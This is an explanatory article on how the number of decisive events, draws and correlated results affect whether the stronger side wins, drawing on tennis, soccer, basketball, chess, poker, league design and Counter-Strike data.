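In the first row, the tennis system is almost as reliable as the best of 45 games and needs about 10% fewer points. The better player would also win a best-of-273-points match about 95% of the time, but that match would last nearly 250 points on average, even if play stopped once a player had won 137.

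The last row is an exception to the rule that length is almost all that matters. The servers are so strong that the better player loses only about one service game in 700, and the weaker player about one in 45. In the 60-game system, roughly half of matches reach 30–30, and a single short tiebreak then decides them. Most of the earlier points had little chance of affecting the result. The set system is more reliable here despite using fewer points, because each new set gives the better player another chance to win a tiebreak or one of the opponent's service games. The best of 45 games is more reliable still, but it can last very long. Between two players who each win 90% of points on serve, it would average about 3,100 points, compared with 287 for five sets.

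## Are upsets more common in low-scoring sports?

Soccer, or association football, has very few decisive events. *Football is becoming boring* (Maimone and Yasseri, 2019) reports 236,323 goals in 87,816 matches in the top divisions of eleven European countries, an average of 2.7 per match. A National Basketball Association (NBA) game has about 92 scores, according to *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports* (Merritt and Clauset, 2013). If the better team had the same edge on every score in both sports, soccer would have far more upsets. Real leagues only partly fit this pattern, because the gap between the teams also differs by sport.

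### Goals as random arrivals

The usual model of scoring assumes that each team has a small, constant chance of scoring at every moment, regardless of the score and of how long ago the last goal came. The number of goals a team scores then follows a Poisson distribution. A team that averages α goals scores exactly k with chance α^k × e^(−α) / k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1.

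Suppose the favourite scores 60% of all goals. In a match with 2.7 expected goals, it averages 1.62 and the underdog 1.08. By the formula, the favourite scores no goals 20% of the time, one goal 32% and two goals 26%. The underdog scores none 34% of the time and one 37%. The two totals are independent, so the chance of any final score is the product of the two sides' chances. A 1–0 win for the favourite has a chance of 11%, and a 1–1 draw 12%. Over all possible scores, the favourite wins 50% of matches, draws 25% and loses 25%.

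| Expected goals in total | Favourite wins | Draw | Underdog wins | Underdog's share, counting a draw as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 46% | 20% | 43% |
| 2.7 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 38% |
| 10 | 68% | 11% | 21% | 27% |
| 30 | 84% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| 100 | 97% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Outright upsets are rarer with one expected goal than with 2.7, because nearly half of matches with one expected goal end in a draw. The upset rate in the last column, which splits the draws between the two sides, falls steadily as goals become more common. This follows from the square-root law. The favourite's expected lead is 0.33 times its standard deviation in a soccer match and twice its standard deviation in a game with 100 scores. For this favourite to win 90% of the time, a match would need about 41 expected goals, as many as in fifteen ordinary matches.

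A wider gap between the teams raises the stronger side's chance of winning, as more goals do. A side that scores 75% of the goals wins 69% of matches when 2.7 goals are expected, about as often as a side that scores 60% wins when ten are expected.

The model fits real scoring well. Merritt and Clauset tested it on more than 1.25 million scores from over 40,000 games of basketball, ice hockey, and professional and college American football. The number of scores per game and the time between them were close to the Poisson prediction, and one score did not make another more likely soon after. Scoring is slower at the start of a period and speeds up at the end. In hockey it rises to more than three times the average rate in the closing moments, when a losing team may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker.

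Soccer scores fit a Poisson distribution slightly less well. In *Are soccer matches badly designed experiments?*, Skinner and Freeman (2009) found more high scores in World Cup matches from 1938 to 2006, in which teams averaged 1.43 goals, than a single Poisson distribution predicts. Combining strong and weak teams, which have different averages, naturally produces such an excess, though some researchers also think that scoring encourages a team to score again.

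### Upset rates in real leagues

*Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, by Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner, is the largest comparison of upset rates, covering just over 300,000 games played between 1888 and 2005. It treats the team with the worse record at the time of each game as the underdog, leaves out games between teams with equal records, and counts a draw as half a win for each side. The last column below is a rough recalculation that ignores draws.

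| League | Games | Upset rate | Share of games drawn | Upset rate without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English soccer | 43,350 | 45.2% | 24.6% | about 44% |
| Baseball | 163,720 | 44.1% | none | 44% |
| Ice hockey | 39,563 | 41.4% | 14.4% | about 40% |
| Basketball | 43,254 | 36.5% | none | 37% |
| American football | 11,770 | 36.4% | 1.6% | about 36% |

Soccer has the highest upset rate only because of how Ben-Naim and colleagues counted draws. Underdogs won about a third of soccer matches outright, and when draws are excluded, soccer and baseball have the same upset rate.

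A team's record is also an imperfect guide to its strength, especially in American football, where teams in this data averaged only 14 games a season. If every game were a coin toss, winning percentages would have a standard deviation of 13 points after 14 games, but only 4 points after the about 155 games of a baseball season. Some of the "upsets" in the table are therefore wins by the better team. This problem seems small. When Ben-Naim and colleagues dropped the first half of every season, the upset rates changed by less than 0.7 percentage points on average, and dropping games between teams with similar records changed them even less.

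Betting odds give a better estimate of strength because they reflect injuries, home advantage and anything else the public knows. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, converted the odds for about 55,000 North American games between 2006 and 2016 into chances of winning, which closely matched the actual results. They used these chances to estimate every team's strength in every week, then simulated games between randomly chosen pairs of teams at a neutral venue.

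The better team's median chance of winning was 67% in basketball, 64% in American football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. The better team had more than a 75% chance in 27% of the simulated basketball games and 20% of the American football games, but in almost none of the ice hockey or baseball games. Home advantage widens the differences between the sports because it is largest in basketball, where a home team beats an equal opponent 62% of the time, compared with 54% in baseball.

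Lopez and colleagues also simulated play-offs with series of different lengths. Each round of a 16-team baseball tournament would have to last about 75 games to reward the stronger teams as reliably as basketball's best-of-seven rounds do. The median figures give a similar result, since a team with a 67% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-seven series 83% of the time, while a team with a 56% chance needs a best-of-75 to reach 85%. Basketball would be as unpredictable as the other three sports if its play-offs had only eight teams and one game per round.

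### Few scores or close teams?

American football has few scores and few upsets, so the number of scores cannot fully explain how common upsets are. Lopez and colleagues find that, compared with baseball, the spread of team strength is 3.6 times as wide in basketball, 3.1 times in American football and 1.3 times in ice hockey. However, they measure strength by the chance of winning a game, which already depends on the number of scores.

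A rough calculation can separate the two effects. The square-root law relates the better team's chance of winning, the number of scores in a game and the team's share of those scores, so any two of these give the third. The last column of the table shows how often the better team in each sport would win if its share of the scores stayed the same but games had as many scores as in basketball.

| Sport | Scores per game | Better team wins (median) | Implied share of scores | Better team would win with 92 scores |
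|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 92 | 67% | 52% | 67% |
| American football | 7.3 | 64% | 57% | 90% |
| Ice hockey | 5.4 | 57% | 54% | 77% |

The better team's edge on each score is nearly three times as large in American football as in basketball, which mostly makes up for football having fewer scores. If a basketball game stopped after about seven scores, the better team would win only 55% of the time. Basketball has few upsets because it has many scores, while American football has few because one team is usually much more likely to get each score.

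Baseball teams are evenly matched and score fairly few runs. A game has about nine runs, which would put the better team's share between 52% and 53%, close to the basketball figure. The true share is probably a little higher, because one hit can bring in several runs, so a game has fewer than nine independent events.

The basketball estimate agrees with a separate one from *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (Clauset, Kogan and Redner, 2015), which uses a distribution of NBA team strengths chosen to reproduce how scores develop during games. In a typical pairing from that distribution, the better team gets about 52% of the scores. The hockey figure is less certain because Clauset and colleagues count 5.4 goals per game, the number in the table, while Merritt and Clauset count only 3.8 over the same ten years. With the lower count, the better team's implied share of goals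 is slightly higher, between 54% and 55% instead of 54%.

The calculation also treats all scores as equal and independent. In American football, most scores are worth either three or seven points, and a team usually needs a series of successful plays to score. A better team's advantage can accumulate over those plays, which may explain part of its large edge on each score.

A comparison of more sports gives little support to the idea that low scoring causes upsets. In *Why is soccer so popular*, Vicente, Alleck and colleagues (2024) examined men's international tournaments in 12 sports. They ranked teams by their results in earlier tournaments, selected matches with a larger gap in rank than was typical for that sport, and calculated how often the lower-ranked team won or drew.

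| Sport | Lower-ranked team wins or draws | Goals or points per team per minute of play |
|---|---|---|
| Water polo | 37% | 0.56 |
| Soccer | 36% | 0.03 |
| Field hockey | 31% | 0.07 |
| Ice hockey | 30% | 0.12 |
| Basketball | 25% | 2.4 |
| Volleyball | 22% | 1.0 |
| Handball | 21% | 0.46 |
| Futsal | 17% | 0.15 |
| Cricket | 15% | not given |
| Lacrosse | 8% | 0.21 |
| Rugby | 7% | 0.20 |
| Roller hockey | 5% | 0.20 |

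Soccer, field hockey and ice hockey have the fewest goals and all rank near the top for upsets, but water polo has many more goals and ranks above them. Vicente and colleagues found slightly fewer upsets in sports where scoring is rarer, a weak correlation in the opposite direction from the simple explanation. Their scale of scoring rarity runs from 0 for basketball to 1 for soccer and places rugby at 0.93, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between basketball and the other sports. If the sports are ranked by scoring rate instead, the correlation is close to zero.

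This is weak evidence against the Poisson model, because the study does not hold the gap in talent constant. Roller hockey and ice hockey have fairly similar scoring rates, yet the lower-ranked team avoids defeat six times as often in ice hockey. A few countries far stronger than the rest could produce such a difference in any sport. The study also counts a draw as a full success for the weaker team, which raises soccer's rate of underdog success relative to other sports. The closest comparison is between soccer and futsal, its five-a-side indoor version. Futsal has about five times as many goals per minute and half the rate of underdog success. That fits the model, though the two sports also differ in which countries are strong.

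### How safe is a lead?

The random arrival of scores also determines how likely a lead is to last. Clauset and colleagues model the lead as a random walk, which moves up when one team scores and down when the other does. Between equal teams, a lead is safe if the trailing team never draws level.

Once the scores are level, either team is equally likely to finish ahead, so a trailing team that draws level goes on to win half the time. The chance that it draws level is therefore twice the chance that it finishes ahead. The change in the lead over the second half of an NBA game has a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. A team that leads by 18 at half-time finishes behind about 4.5% of the time, so its opponent draws level about 9% of the time and the lead is roughly 90% safe.

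The random spread in the remaining scoring shrinks with the square root of the time left, so a lead half as large is equally safe when a quarter as much time remains. In basketball, a 10-point lead has a 90% chance of holding with just under eight minutes to play. In ice hockey, where goals are scarce, a team needs a lead of just over two goals at the start of the final 20-minute period to have the same chance.

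The model is accurate for hockey and basketball, though it overstates the safety of basketball leads by at most 6.2 percentage points. In American football, small leads are safer than the model predicts, especially in college games, where Clauset and colleagues suggest that teams are often badly mismatched. If so, the team in front is usually the stronger one and likely to extend its lead.

Basketball scores are not quite independent either, because the team that has just scored gives up the ball and gets the next score only 36% of the time. This alternation helps the better team by keeping leads smaller than they would be if each score were a coin toss. Allowing for it lowers the better team's implied share of the scores to just under 52%. Merritt and Clauset also find that a team becomes less likely to score next as its lead grows, perhaps because coaches rest their best players when ahead.

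They used these patterns to predict the winner from the score during the game. In American football, their predictions were right more than 80% of the time after three scores, while in basketball they needed more than 40 scores to reach that accuracy. In both sports, that point comes a little over two fifths of the way through an average game.

Leading for most of a game is weak evidence that a team is better. In November 2010 the Denver Nuggets led the Chicago Bulls for 2,601 of the 2,880 seconds and won by one point. In the random-walk model, one team leads for at least 90% of the time in about 40% of games between equal teams. A team that takes an early lead often keeps it by chance, because the score may take a long time to return to a tie.

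### A soccer match as an experiment

Skinner and Freeman treat a soccer match as an experiment to find out which team is better on the day. They use the final score to calculate the chance that the losing team was the stronger one. They assume that, before the match, every scoring rate is equally likely for either team. For a given score, this chance then equals that of a particular result in a few tosses of a fair coin. After a 2–1 win, for example, it is the chance of at least three heads in four tosses, or 31%.

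| Final score | Chance that the loser was the better team |
|---|---|
| 1–0 | 25% |
| 2–1 | 31% |
| 2–0 | 12.5% |
| 3–1 | 19% |
| 3–0 | 6% |

A team would need to win by three or four goals to give 90% confidence that it was the better side. Only five of the 64 matches at the 2006 World Cup met that standard.

For World Cup matches with a winner, the average chance of a misleading result is 20%. It rises to 27% when Skinner and Freeman include draws and treat the penalty shoot-outs that settle them as coin tosses. Once 16 teams remain, the best team must avoid a misleading result in four knockout rounds to win the World Cup, and its chance of doing so is 0.73⁴, or about 28%.

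Skinner and Freeman checked the error rate with groups of three teams that had all played one another. If the better team always won, A could never beat B while B beat C and C beat A. Such circles should appear in 16% of groups if the error rate is 20%, and in 25% if results are pure chance. Skinner and Freeman found them in 17 of 147 groups without a draw, or 12%. The difference from 16% could be luck, but taken at face value, 12% implies an error rate of about 13% in matches with a winner. The best team would then win the cup from the last 16 about 37% of the time.

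Two of their simplifications push the 28% figure in opposite directions. They apply an average error rate to every match, which makes the figure too low because the best team is likely to be further ahead of its opponents than two typical teams are from each other. They also allow for very large differences between teams before each match. World Cup teams are closer than that, so the error rate should be higher, and Skinner and Freeman call their own figure optimistic.

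The better soccer team would win more reliably if the goals were larger, which would raise scores, or if extra time continued until one team had a convincing lead. Either change would turn soccer into a very different game. Because upsets are more likely when fewer goals are scored, a weaker team can gain by slowing a match down to reduce scoring.

### Has soccer become more predictable?

In several large European leagues, soccer became more predictable between the 1993–94 and 2018–19 seasons. Maimone and Yasseri predicted each match from the two teams' recent results, giving more credit for wins over strong opponents. They used the same method throughout, so better forecasting could not explain a trend. Their accuracy score is the chance that the model rated the home team's prospects higher in a randomly chosen home win than in a randomly chosen home loss, so 0.5 is no better than guessing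 and 1 is perfect.

Accuracy rose in England, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal, Scotland and Spain. It was roughly stable in Belgium and Italy, and fell in Greece and Turkey before partly recovering. The leagues moved towards a common value of about 0.75. On the same measure, Lopez and colleagues used betting odds and report 0.76 for basketball, 0.68 for American football and about 0.60 for baseball and hockey. By this standard, association football, the lowest-scoring of these sports, had become almost as predictable as basketball, the highest-scoring. This is partly because Maimone and Yasseri left out draws, which removed many of the closest matches.

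The trend seems to come from wider gaps between teams. In every league, predictability was higher in seasons when points were spread less evenly among the teams, with correlations from 0.41 in Belgium to 0.87 in Spain. The two measures overlap, because a league in which the same few teams keep winning is both unequal and easy to predict. Maimone and Yasseri suspect that rich clubs win more, earn more and buy better players, but they did not test the role of money.

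Ben-Naim and colleagues found the same trend over a longer period, with English soccer becoming less competitive over the 60 years to 2005. American football became more competitive over about 40 years. They attribute this to revenue sharing, harder schedules for strong teams and the draft, which distributes new players among the teams.

A modest change in the gap between teams noticeably affects results in a low-scoring game. With 2.7 expected goals per match, a favourite whose share of the goals rises from 60% to 65% wins 56% of its matches instead of 50%, and loses 20% instead of 25%.

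## How long must a chess or poker match be to find the better player?

Only about a quarter to a third of games between elite chess players have a winner. A world championship match of 12 or 14 games therefore usually has three to five decisive games, not many more than the number of goals in a soccer match. In poker every hand has a winner, but the cards add so much luck that the better player can still be behind after thousands of hands.

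### Ratings and match length

Chess organisations measure strength with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win is worth one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In a game with draws, a player's expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw, and the player's edge is how far that score exceeds one half. A 50-point rating advantage gives an expected score of 57%. The chess program Stockfish is rated about 3700 and the human record is 2882, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*. That gap of more than 800 points gives Stockfish an expected score of 99%.

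A match calculation also needs the share of draws, which the formula does not give. If 60% of games are drawn, a better player with a 50-point advantage wins 27% of games and loses 13%. This player wins a 12-game match about 72% of the time, ties 13% of the time and loses 15%. Over 48 games, the better player wins the match 93% of the time, ties 3% and loses 4%.

| Rating advantage | Expected score | Better player wins a 12-game match | Games needed to win 95% of matches |
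|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 47% | about 1,340 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 54% | about 340 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 72% | about 57 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 93% | about 15 |

All four rows assume that 60% of games are drawn. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of games needed, which follows from the square-root law. No championship format can reliably identify the better of two players who are 10 points apart.

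### Draws can help the better player

Draws help the stronger player if the expected score stays the same, even though they leave fewer games to decide the match. Without draws, a player with an expected score of 57% wins a 12-game match only 59% of the time, ties 20% and loses 21%.

Over twelve games, the better player's expected lead is 1.7 wins, whether there are no draws or 60% of games are drawn. But the lead varies less with draws, because a draw leaves it unchanged. Its standard deviation is 3.4 wins without draws and 2.1 with 60% draws. Twelve games with that many draws are therefore as informative as about 31 games without any.

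*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) gives draw rates of up to 65–75% among elite players and 95% among top chess engines. An engine that drew 95% of its games against a rival and won the other 5% would have an expected score of only 52.5%. But it would win a 100-game match 99.4% of the time, because it never loses and one win is enough. A player with the same expected score and no draws would win such a match 66% of the time.

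Draws help the underdog if they replace both sides' wins in proportion to how often each side wins. In the 12-game example, the better player wins 68% of the decisive games. If that share stays the same but the draw rate rises from 60% to 80%, the better player's expected score falls from 57% to less than 54%. Their chance of winning the match falls from 72% to 59%, and tied matches become much more common.

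Vladimir Kramnik used draws in this way to take the world title from Garry Kasparov in 2000. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) recounts that he played an unfashionable opening, the Berlin Defence, four times as Black and drew all four games. White normally scores 54–56%, according to Qi, so Kasparov could have expected to do better than a draw in these games.

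### Recent world championships

In the 2018 world championship, Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 classical games, which are played at the traditional slow pace. Even if each game had a 75% chance of being drawn, 12 draws in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. The draws suggested that the gap between the players was probably small, but gave almost no evidence about which of them was better. Carlsen then won a tie-break of faster games.

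In the 2024 match, five of the 14 games had a winner. Gukesh Dommaraju beat the champion, Ding Liren, by 7.5 to 6.5, as Sportnet's *Sindarov si udržal svoj náskok* (2026) reports. Gukesh's rating was 55 points higher, close to the advantage in the example above, yet the score was level before the last game.

Gukesh was the underdog when he defended the title in 2026. Kommersant's *Без сомнений в узбеке* gives ratings of 2710 for Gukesh and 2782 for his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov. If 60% of games are drawn, a player with a 72-point advantage would win a 14-game match about 85% of the time. But The Indian Express' *Gukesh’s struggle not a surprise for Niemann* (2026) quotes the grandmaster Hans Niemann as saying in July that "in one match over 14 games, anything can happen".

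After eight games, on 3 December, Sindarov led 5–3 with two wins and six draws. According to ETV Bharat's *Game 8 Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026), only three players have won the title after falling two points behind. If the two players were equally strong and drew 60% of games, Gukesh would have a 5% chance of winning outright in the remaining six games and an 11% chance of forcing a tie-break. With 16 games left, his chance of winning outright would be about 16%. Steinitz had the advantage of much longer matches when he recovered from such deficits in 1886 and 1892.

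### Many moves in one game

Each move in a chess game is a chance to make a mistake, and gambler's ruin gives a simple model of the game. Suppose the stronger player gains a small advantage twice as often as the weaker one, and each gain cancels an earlier gain by the opponent. The stronger player would win 67% of the time if a single gain decided the game, 89% if winning required a lead of three gains, and 97% if it required a lead of five.

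In *Move-by-move dynamics of the advantage in chess matches reveals population-level learning*, Ribeiro, Mendes and colleagues (2012) used a chess engine to estimate White's advantage, in pawns, after every move of 73,444 high-level games. If the players were equal and the moves independent, the variance of the advantage would grow in proportion to the number of moves. If one player were better, that player's advantage would also drift steadily upwards, and the variance over a large set of unequal pairings would grow with the square of the number of moves. In drawn games, they found that it grew roughly as the number of moves to the power of 1.5, between these two rates.

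Moves in real chess games are not independent, since large and small changes in the advantage alternate more often than they would by chance. The first seven to ten moves add almost no spread to the advantage, because players follow openings that they know to be balanced. Games with a winner mostly look like draws until the last few moves, when the advantage suddenly grows.

One or two errors can decide a game between two very strong players. In the fifth game of the 2026 championship, Gukesh offered to exchange queens, which led to a lost endgame. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026) calls this the first major mistake of the match, and Sindarov won in 47 moves. A game between a master and a beginner has many more errors, nearly all by the beginner, so the master can make an occasional mistake and still win.

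The stronger player can be worse at some kinds of decision. The chess program Stockfish misjudges some "fortresses", positions in which a player with fewer pieces can block all progress, and a beginner may recognize the draw before the program does. Such positions are rare, so they hardly affect its results. But opponents have exploited a more serious weakness in programs that play Go.

### Playing with fewer pieces

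In games at odds, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, which is like starting with a smaller stock in the gambler's ruin model. A player who is one step from defeat and five from victory, but gains a step twice as often as the opponent, still wins 51% of the time. If the players were equal, a player in that position would win 17% of the time.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14 at odds to see how much extra material an amateur would need to beat it. He estimates his rating at about 1100, which would give him roughly one chance in a million of winning with equal pieces. He won about 2% of games when Stockfish started without a rook, about 50% when it started without its two bishops, and about 90% when it started without its queen.

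He tried to avoid large blunders and exchange as many pieces as possible. By the usual piece values, he starts a game at queen odds with 39 points of material against 30, a 30% advantage. After both sides exchange all their bishops and knights, he has 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with. Rook odds are much harder because the extra rook does little in the corner until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of the missing material.

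The test was small and informal, with one player who chose the conditions himself and improved as he went along. He won nine of ten games at queen odds, which is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. At rook odds he won one of about 50 games, and he describes only four games at two-bishop odds.

Stockfish was also a poor choice of opponent for measuring how far skill can make up for missing pieces. It searches for the move that is best against perfect replies, but a player who starts far behind needs the opponent to make mistakes. Developers of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have trained versions for games at odds, and these have done far better against much stronger humans.

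| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Starting time for the human | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 3–7 |
| GM Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes | 15–3 |
| GM Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mixed fast games | 9.5–4.5 |
| GM Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes | 3.5–4.5 |
| GM Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
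| Club players and masters, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes | 22–9 |
| GM Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes | 14–20 |

Navara played an ordinary Leela network with adjusted settings. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), which reports the Lenderman match, describes the specialised network that followed later that year. The Navara and Liang results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so their results differed mostly because the network had improved, and partly because of luck.

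More thinking time helps the human. Benjamin won the first classical match at knight odds with two wins, five draws and one loss, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. He won the first two games by keeping the position closed, lost the fifth after overlooking a move, and then played safely to protect his lead. The match is weak evidence, because only three of its eight games were decisive and an equal player would win at least two of those three half the time. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost at rook odds despite having the white pieces in eight of 14 games. Nakamura had lost an earlier blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2.

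The tournament at rook odds in Jerusalem was larger, with 31 classical games against players whose average rating was 2166. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a performance rating of 2321 with a sampling error of more than 100 points in either direction. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the engine usually won by gradually reducing its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, then gaining the rest from its opponent's smaller errors. Every human winner had an accuracy score of at least 97% when an engine checked the moves, while some players lost with scores of 90–92%.

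Even with a much larger handicap, an upset is still possible if the human must play quickly. In a public challenge in 2026, Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without a knight. Titled players played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus a second per move, and only Xiong came out ahead. He scored 20 out of 34, but a player who was only Leela's equal at these odds would score at least that up to one time in five, so there is some doubt that he was the better player. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that humans needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the engine. A player with a winning position had to avoid serious errors throughout, usually with little time left.

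### Why poker takes thousands of hands

In no-limit Texas hold'em, the usual form of poker in these experiments, players bet on hidden cards and may stake all their chips at any time. The player with the most chips wins the match, so the size of each win matters as well as the number of wins. Professionals measure results in multiples of the big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand.

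In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four professionals. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. Brown and Sandholm calculated that if the two sides were equal, a result this good would happen by luck about 0.02% of the time. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 14 big blinds per hand, about 100 times the average win.

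So the program's advantage in a single hand was similar to betting on heads with a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time. The table gives the chance that a player with the same average win and spread of results is ahead after a given number of hands.

| Hands | Better player is ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 26,000 | 95% |
| 120,000 | 99.98% |

In 2015, four professionals beat Claudico, an earlier program from the same university, by about 733,000 chips over 80,000 hands, or 0.09 big blinds per hand. Claudico's developers called the match a statistical tie because, even over that many hands, the margin fell short of the usual 95% standard of confidence.

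The organisers of the Libratus match reduced luck by having two professionals play each deal in separate rooms, with each professional holding the cards that Libratus held in the other room. This does not remove all the luck, since different betting can lead to very different pots from the same cards.

Pluribus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm, played six-player poker, in which swapping all the cards fairly would take many more tables, so they used a statistical method called AIVAT instead. It estimates how much each lucky or unlucky card changed the program's prospects and subtracts that amount from the result. These corrections average zero, so they don't favour either side even when the estimates are poor, but poor estimates remove less of the noise.

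In the main experiment in 2019, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. The chance of doing this well by luck was about 3%, which is fairly good evidence that Pluribus was better, but the size of its advantage was very uncertain. Its developers estimated that the AIVAT correction for luck had cut the number of hands needed about tenfold. Without it, a player with the same advantage would lose money over 10,000 hands roughly 27% of the time, and would need about 70,000 hands to finish ahead 95% of the time.

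### Finding the best of many teams

A league needs far more games than a match between two players because it has to separate its best team from all the others. In *How to Choose a Champion*, Ben-Naim and Hengartner analyse a league of N teams in which the better team in each game has the same chance p of winning. The total number of games needed for the best team to finish first reliably grows as N³.

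The number of games each team must play grows as N², because the top two teams have closer records in a larger league. Both beat any weaker team with chance p, so their records differ on average only because of the games they play against each other. If opponents are chosen at random, the top two teams meet in an average of one in every N − 1 of their games, so the best team's expected share of wins exceeds the second-best team's by only (2p − 1)/(N − 1). Since there are N teams, the total number of games in the league grows as N³.

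If p is 60%, each team in a league of ten would have to play about 2,600 games, or about 13,000 in all, for the best team to finish ahead of the second-best 95% of the time. A league of 20 would need about 117,000 games in all, nearly nine times as many. If every team played every other team twice, as in most soccer leagues, the league of ten would play 90 games and the league of 20 would play 380. The top two teams would need only about 65 games for the same certainty if they played only each other, but no one knows in advance which two teams those are.

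A preliminary round solves much of this problem by removing weak teams after a small number of games. Ben-Naim and Hengartner calculate that the best arrangement keeps about N^(3/5) of the N teams for the final league and reduces the total to about N^(9/5) games. For 1,000 teams, that means on the order of 250,000 games instead of a billion. In their simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 teams, the best team won 70% of the time with a preliminary round, the same as in a full league of N³ games. One of the top three teams won 98% of the time.

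Actual seasons are much too short to identify the best team reliably. In baseball, the best team has the best record about 30% of the time. Simulations in *Randomness in Competitions*, which use real upset rates and season lengths, give 32% for ice hockey, 30% for American football and 45% for basketball. Baseball has more upsets than American football, but its season has 162 games instead of 16, so the two sports have almost the same result.

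Even a short season rarely produces a very weak champion. When every team in a league of N plays every other, about the top √N teams have a realistic chance of finishing first, which is four teams in a league of 16. The chance that the worst team wins shrinks exponentially as the league grows. A 16-team knockout tournament needs only 15 games, but the worst team can win it with four victories. If it has a 40% chance in each game, it wins the tournament 2.6% of the time.

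## When do more decisive events fail to help the stronger side?

Most of the calculations so far assume that events are independent, that everyone knows which side has the edge, and that the edge stays the same. If one of these assumptions is false, a longer contest may do little for the stronger side and can even favour the weaker one.

### Linked events

Suppose a team wins 55% of events on average but has good days and bad days. On about one day in three, its chance of winning each event is below 39% or above 71%. The chance is the same for every event on a given day, so a team that wins the first event is more likely to be having a good day and to win the next. The correlation between the results of two events on the same day, r, is 0.1 for this team. It would be 0 if the results were independent and 1 if they were always the same.

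Correlation makes the lead more variable. If one event contributes a variance of v, then n independent events have a total variance of nv. When events are correlated, each one also varies together with the n − 1 others, which raises the total to nv × (1 + (n − 1)r). The expected lead stays the same, so the ratio of lead to spread falls, and n linked events are only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

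effective number of events = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, 10 events count as 5.3 independent events, 100 as 9.2 and 1,000 as 9.9. The count never exceeds 1/r, or 10, because the random spread eventually grows as fast as the expected lead. The table shows how often a side that wins 55% of events on average wins the whole contest.

| Events | Independent | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
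| 11 | 63% | 63% | 59% |
| 101 | 84% | 76% | 62% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 83% | 62% |
| No limit | 100% | 84% | 62% |

When r is 0.1, the team's chance of winning an event is below one half on 38% of days, and on those days it will almost certainly lose a long contest. Extra events on the same day measure the team's form more precisely but don't improve it. Playing on different days would help. If the team plays a contest of 101 events on each of seven days, it has about a 75% chance of winning at least four of the seven contests. If all 707 events take place on one day, its chance of winning is 62%.

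Links between events can also be weak, or can help the stronger side. In tennis, they are weak enough that a model that treats points as independent predicts match results well. In basketball, teams tend to alternate scores, so the correlation is negative and the effective number of events is larger than the actual number.

### A shorter Counter-Strike match

In September 2023, professional Counter-Strike matches went from 30 rounds per map to 24, which let Parshakov study a real change in contest length. Two teams of five play rounds of about two minutes each. They buy weapons with money earned in earlier rounds, so a team that wins one round is often better armed in the next. The game's publisher, Valve, argued that one-sided rounds had become rarer and that fewer rounds were now enough. One leading player predicted "even more random results".

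Parshakov used the first halves of 39,546 maps played from 2022 to 2025. A first half always lasted 15 rounds under the old rules and 12 under the new ones, while a whole map ends as soon as one team has won enough rounds. He compared maps with similar rating gaps so that he would not mistake a mixture of even and uneven pairings for correlation between rounds.

If rounds were independent, the number the favourite won in a 15-round half would have a standard deviation of 1.93. The actual standard deviation was 2.77, so the variance was about twice as large and 15 rounds were equivalent to only about 7.3 independent ones. One team won at least 12 rounds in 16% of halves, compared with an expected 4%. Scores of 8–7 were about half as common as expected.

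These figures imply a correlation of about 0.074 between rounds. By the formula, 12 rounds then carry as much information as 6.6 independent ones, and removing a fifth of the rounds removes only a tenth of the information. To measure how well a half separates strong teams from weak ones, Parshakov divided the extra lead that comes with a higher rating by the random spread of the lead. This ratio should fall by 5% after the change, compared with 11% if rounds were independent.

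The measured fall over the four years was 10% (95% interval 1% to 18%), which is consistent with the prediction. In the ten months around the change it was 35% (95% interval 19% to 48%), which is too large to be explained by the loss of three rounds per half. In those ten months, a favourite with the median rating advantage went from winning 55.7% of first halves to 53.7%, counting a draw as half a win. The shorter half accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of that drop.

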